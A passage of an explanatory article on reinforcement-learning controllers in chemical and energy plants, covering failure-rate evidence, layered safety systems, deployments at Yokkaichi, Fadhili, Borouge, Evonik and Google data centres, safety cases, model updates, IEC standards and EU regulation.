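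Operating experience from many plants could shorten the 34 years. In principle, 34 identical towers could accumulate the same hours in one year. But each policy is trained for its own plant, so a clean record on one tower is only indirect evidence about another.

### Why the AI does not have to meet the target alone

Suppose an owner accepts one overpressure accident in 10,000 years. If the AI controller were the only safeguard, the 3/*N* rule would require 30,000 years of operation without a failure. If the plant also has an SIS that fails on one demand in 200 and a relief valve that fails on one in 100, and their failures are independent, the AI can cause two demands a year and the plant still meets the target. By the same rule, a year and a half of operation without a demand is enough to support that rate.

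IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, applies this reasoning. Under its rules, an owner may not assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for a basic control system that was not built to the standard, whether the system uses PID or a neural network. An AI controller that had run for 100 years without a dangerous failure would still receive no more credit than that. The risk reduction has to come from the other protection layers, which engineers can test separately.

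This argument works only if the AI cannot disable those layers or feed them false information. It also does not cover losses that the SIS was never meant to prevent, such as a month of poor product. The risk of those losses has to be judged from the AI's own record.

### Fadhili, Borouge, Evonik and Google

Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, uses the same algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes several RL agents that control the unit where an amine solution removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time, and left the plant's safety and interlock functions in place. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity.

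The account gives no operating hours or baseline, and it does not specify which valves or setpoints the agents control. The agents could also destabilise one another, like the controllers of the two vessels on a shared steam line. A stepwise rollout can reveal this problem only once the agents involved run together, and the account does not describe how Yokogawa tested them together.

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, completed a proof of concept with Honeywell at its Ruwais site. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported that the trial took place in live production and showed the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and cut operating costs by up to 15%. WAM did not say what, if anything, the AI commanded. The downtime figure is almost certainly a projection. If the site lost 18 days a year to downtime, a 20% reduction would save fewer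 than four, and a trial would have to run for years to measure that.

Evonik, a German chemical company, uses models to recommend operating conditions at plants in Marl and Antwerp, and operators decide whether to apply them. Chemical Processing reports that average daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. The figure comes from a journal article by Evonik's own researchers. The comparison is between two different periods, so a change in feed or weather could have contributed. Alternating weeks with and without the recommendations would separate their effect from these other factors. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically, which would turn the advisory system into a closed loop.

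In 2018, Google's data centres moved from AI that recommended settings for the cooling equipment to AI that controlled it. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had introduced the earlier system in 2016 and reported that it cut cooling energy by up to 40%. In the later version, the AI received a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes and sent back commands, which a local control system checked against its own limits. The companies reported average savings of about 30% compared with the period before AI control. They did not publish how often the local system rejected a command or how often operators took over.

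*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a later and more detailed DeepMind paper, reports savings of about 9% and 13% from live experiments in two commercial buildings. Cooling is an easier case than most chemical processes, because overheated servers can shut themselves down without releasing anything dangerous.

| Installation | What the AI commands | Reported result | Who reports it | What the public accounts leave out |
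|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi tower | Two valves | 40% less steam for holding the level | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | Alarms, trips and rejected advice |
| Fadhili gas plant | Unspecified settings of an acid-gas unit | 10–15% less amine and steam | Aramco and Yokogawa | Baseline, hours, tests of the agents together |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Not stated | Potential gains of up to 20% | Borouge and Honeywell | Duration, measured results |
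| Evonik | Nothing (operators decide) | 6% less steam a day | Evonik | How often operators followed the advice |
| Google data centres | Settings of cooling equipment | About 30% less cooling energy | Google and DeepMind | Rejected commands and takeovers |

These accounts cannot be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail in industry, because companies announce successful projects and probably would not publicize a trial that an operator stopped early.

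### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the Yokkaichi tower, it would start with the harm that wrong valve positions could cause, such as flooding the tower or overheating its base. Engineers usually look for such hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, flow were higher or pressure lower than intended. The team has to include the AI as a possible cause. Japan revised its guidelines partly to explain how AI assessments relate to such traditional methods, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*.

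The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the same council of ministries, offer a way to organise the argument in three layers. Owners first state what the whole system must achieve. From this they derive what the learned component must output, and then what its data, model and software must satisfy. Separate ratings for risk avoidance and performance determine how strict the last set of requirements is.

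In the ministries' worked example for the Yokkaichi tower, the system must never cause conditions outside the equipment's safe operating range, and the corresponding requirement limits the AI's output range. This limit alone does not guarantee safe conditions, because the two valve positions can together flood the tower even when each is within its own range, and a position that is safe at low feed may be unsafe at high feed. The safety case therefore also has to show that the alarms, operators and SIS can cope with the worst combination of permitted commands.

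A second example describes a system by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that sends its output directly to the plant. This example also requires the AI to indicate when the plant is outside the range of conditions it was trained on. Because a learned component produces that warning too, the example limits how often it may wrongly report that conditions are familiar.

Under the guidelines, the level of risk avoidance depends partly on whether a person can prevent the harm. The published assessment of the tower assumed that an operator would judge every recommendation, but in closed-loop operation the operator only monitors. The owner then has to show that an operator can recognise a bad command and take over in time, or assess the risk as if no operator could intervene.

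The guidelines cover only the learned component and leave the rest to existing functional safety standards. They also warn that the changes to equipment and procedures that come with introducing an AI can cause harm even if the AI is reliable, so those changes need their own review.

### Model updates

After an update, the safety case has to cover a different model, whose operating record starts from zero. If the plant retrains its model once a year, no version collects more than 8,760 hours of operation, and the bound on its failure rate never falls below one failure in about four months. In the interview, the Yokkaichi staff were building a new model and planned to return to the present one if it didn't work. That option is valuable, but it protects the plant only if the new model's faults show up before they do damage.

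Changes to the plant matter as much as changes to the model. Yokogawa presents the AI's continued use after plant modifications as a sign of robustness, which it may be, but the earlier evidence came from the unmodified plant. A new heat exchanger, for example, could change how strongly a valve affects the level, and therefore the loop gain, even though the network's weights stay the same.

A well-designed safety case limits how much has to be reassessed when the AI is updated. If it depends less on the particular policy, each update takes less work and the owner can improve the policy more often. Evidence about the SIS, the relief valve and the command limits remains valid if the update does not affect them or cause more frequent demands on them. Engineers do have to renew the evidence about the policy by repeating the simulator tests, comparing the old and new models' commands on recorded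 data, and running the new model in advisory mode for a while. If the update also gives the AI control of another valve or wider limits, they have to repeat the hazard study as well.

### Standards

IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, which covers all industries. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but regulators commonly treat them as good practice. Neither bans neural networks outright. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, and a developer who does so anyway has to justify it. This advice covers only that technique and predates modern deep learning. A larger obstacle is the standard's call for developers to trace each requirement through the design to a test, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

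The standards leave much more freedom outside the safety functions. A plant may use a learned controller in its basic control system as long as the safety instrumented system (SIS) is sufficiently independent of it. IEC 61511 also requires owners to compare the actual number of demands on the SIS with the number they assumed, so an AI that causes more trips than expected should trigger a review.

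ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses how IEC 61508 applies to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. It also recognises that an AI outside the safety function, like the Yokkaichi controller, can affect safety by increasing demands on that function.

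TR 5469 is a technical report, which cannot set requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification and can contain requirements. It was still in draft in 2025, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Until such requirements are established, a developer who wants to put a learned component in an SIS has to negotiate with an assessor, case by case, over what evidence is needed.

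### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning, and machines with such components built in. This wording clearly covers a safety component that keeps learning in operation, but whether it covers a network with frozen weights is open to dispute. A learned controller that performs no safety function falls outside this category.

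The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has two categories of high-risk AI system that can include industrial controllers. The first is safety components of products that need third-party assessment under certain EU laws, including those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The second category, which does not include chemical production, covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

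The 2024 definition of a safety component includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. The second part could cover an ordinary controller on a dangerous process. But a recital on infrastructure describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function, which would exclude most controllers. An owner who relies on a strong SIS can plausibly argue that a failure of the AI alone endangers nobody, but that argument is untested.

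The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, logs, human oversight and evidence of robustness. For systems that keep learning, developers must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem that arises when a controller retrains on its own data. An update that substantially modifies the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. A plant that plans to retrain regularly therefore has a reason to define the permitted changes before the first start-up.

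These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As adopted, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped for learned safety components in machines, so manufacturers need to check the amended text to see which procedure now applies to them.

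| Rule | Learned component inside a safety function | Learned controller outside it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Discouraged for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, otherwise left open | Largely outside its scope | 2010 edition |
| IEC 61511 | Refers developers of new devices to IEC 61508 | Permitted, with limited credit for reliability | 2016 edition |
| TR 5469 | Describes methods, sets no requirements | Considers its effect on demands | January 2024 |
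| Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment if self-evolving | Not in this category | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk if it falls under either route | Depends on whether its failure endangers people or property | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Of the process plants compared above, only Evonik's are in the EU, and operators still make the decisions at those plants. The plants where RL already controls the process are in Japan and Saudi Arabia, where the EU's rules do not apply.
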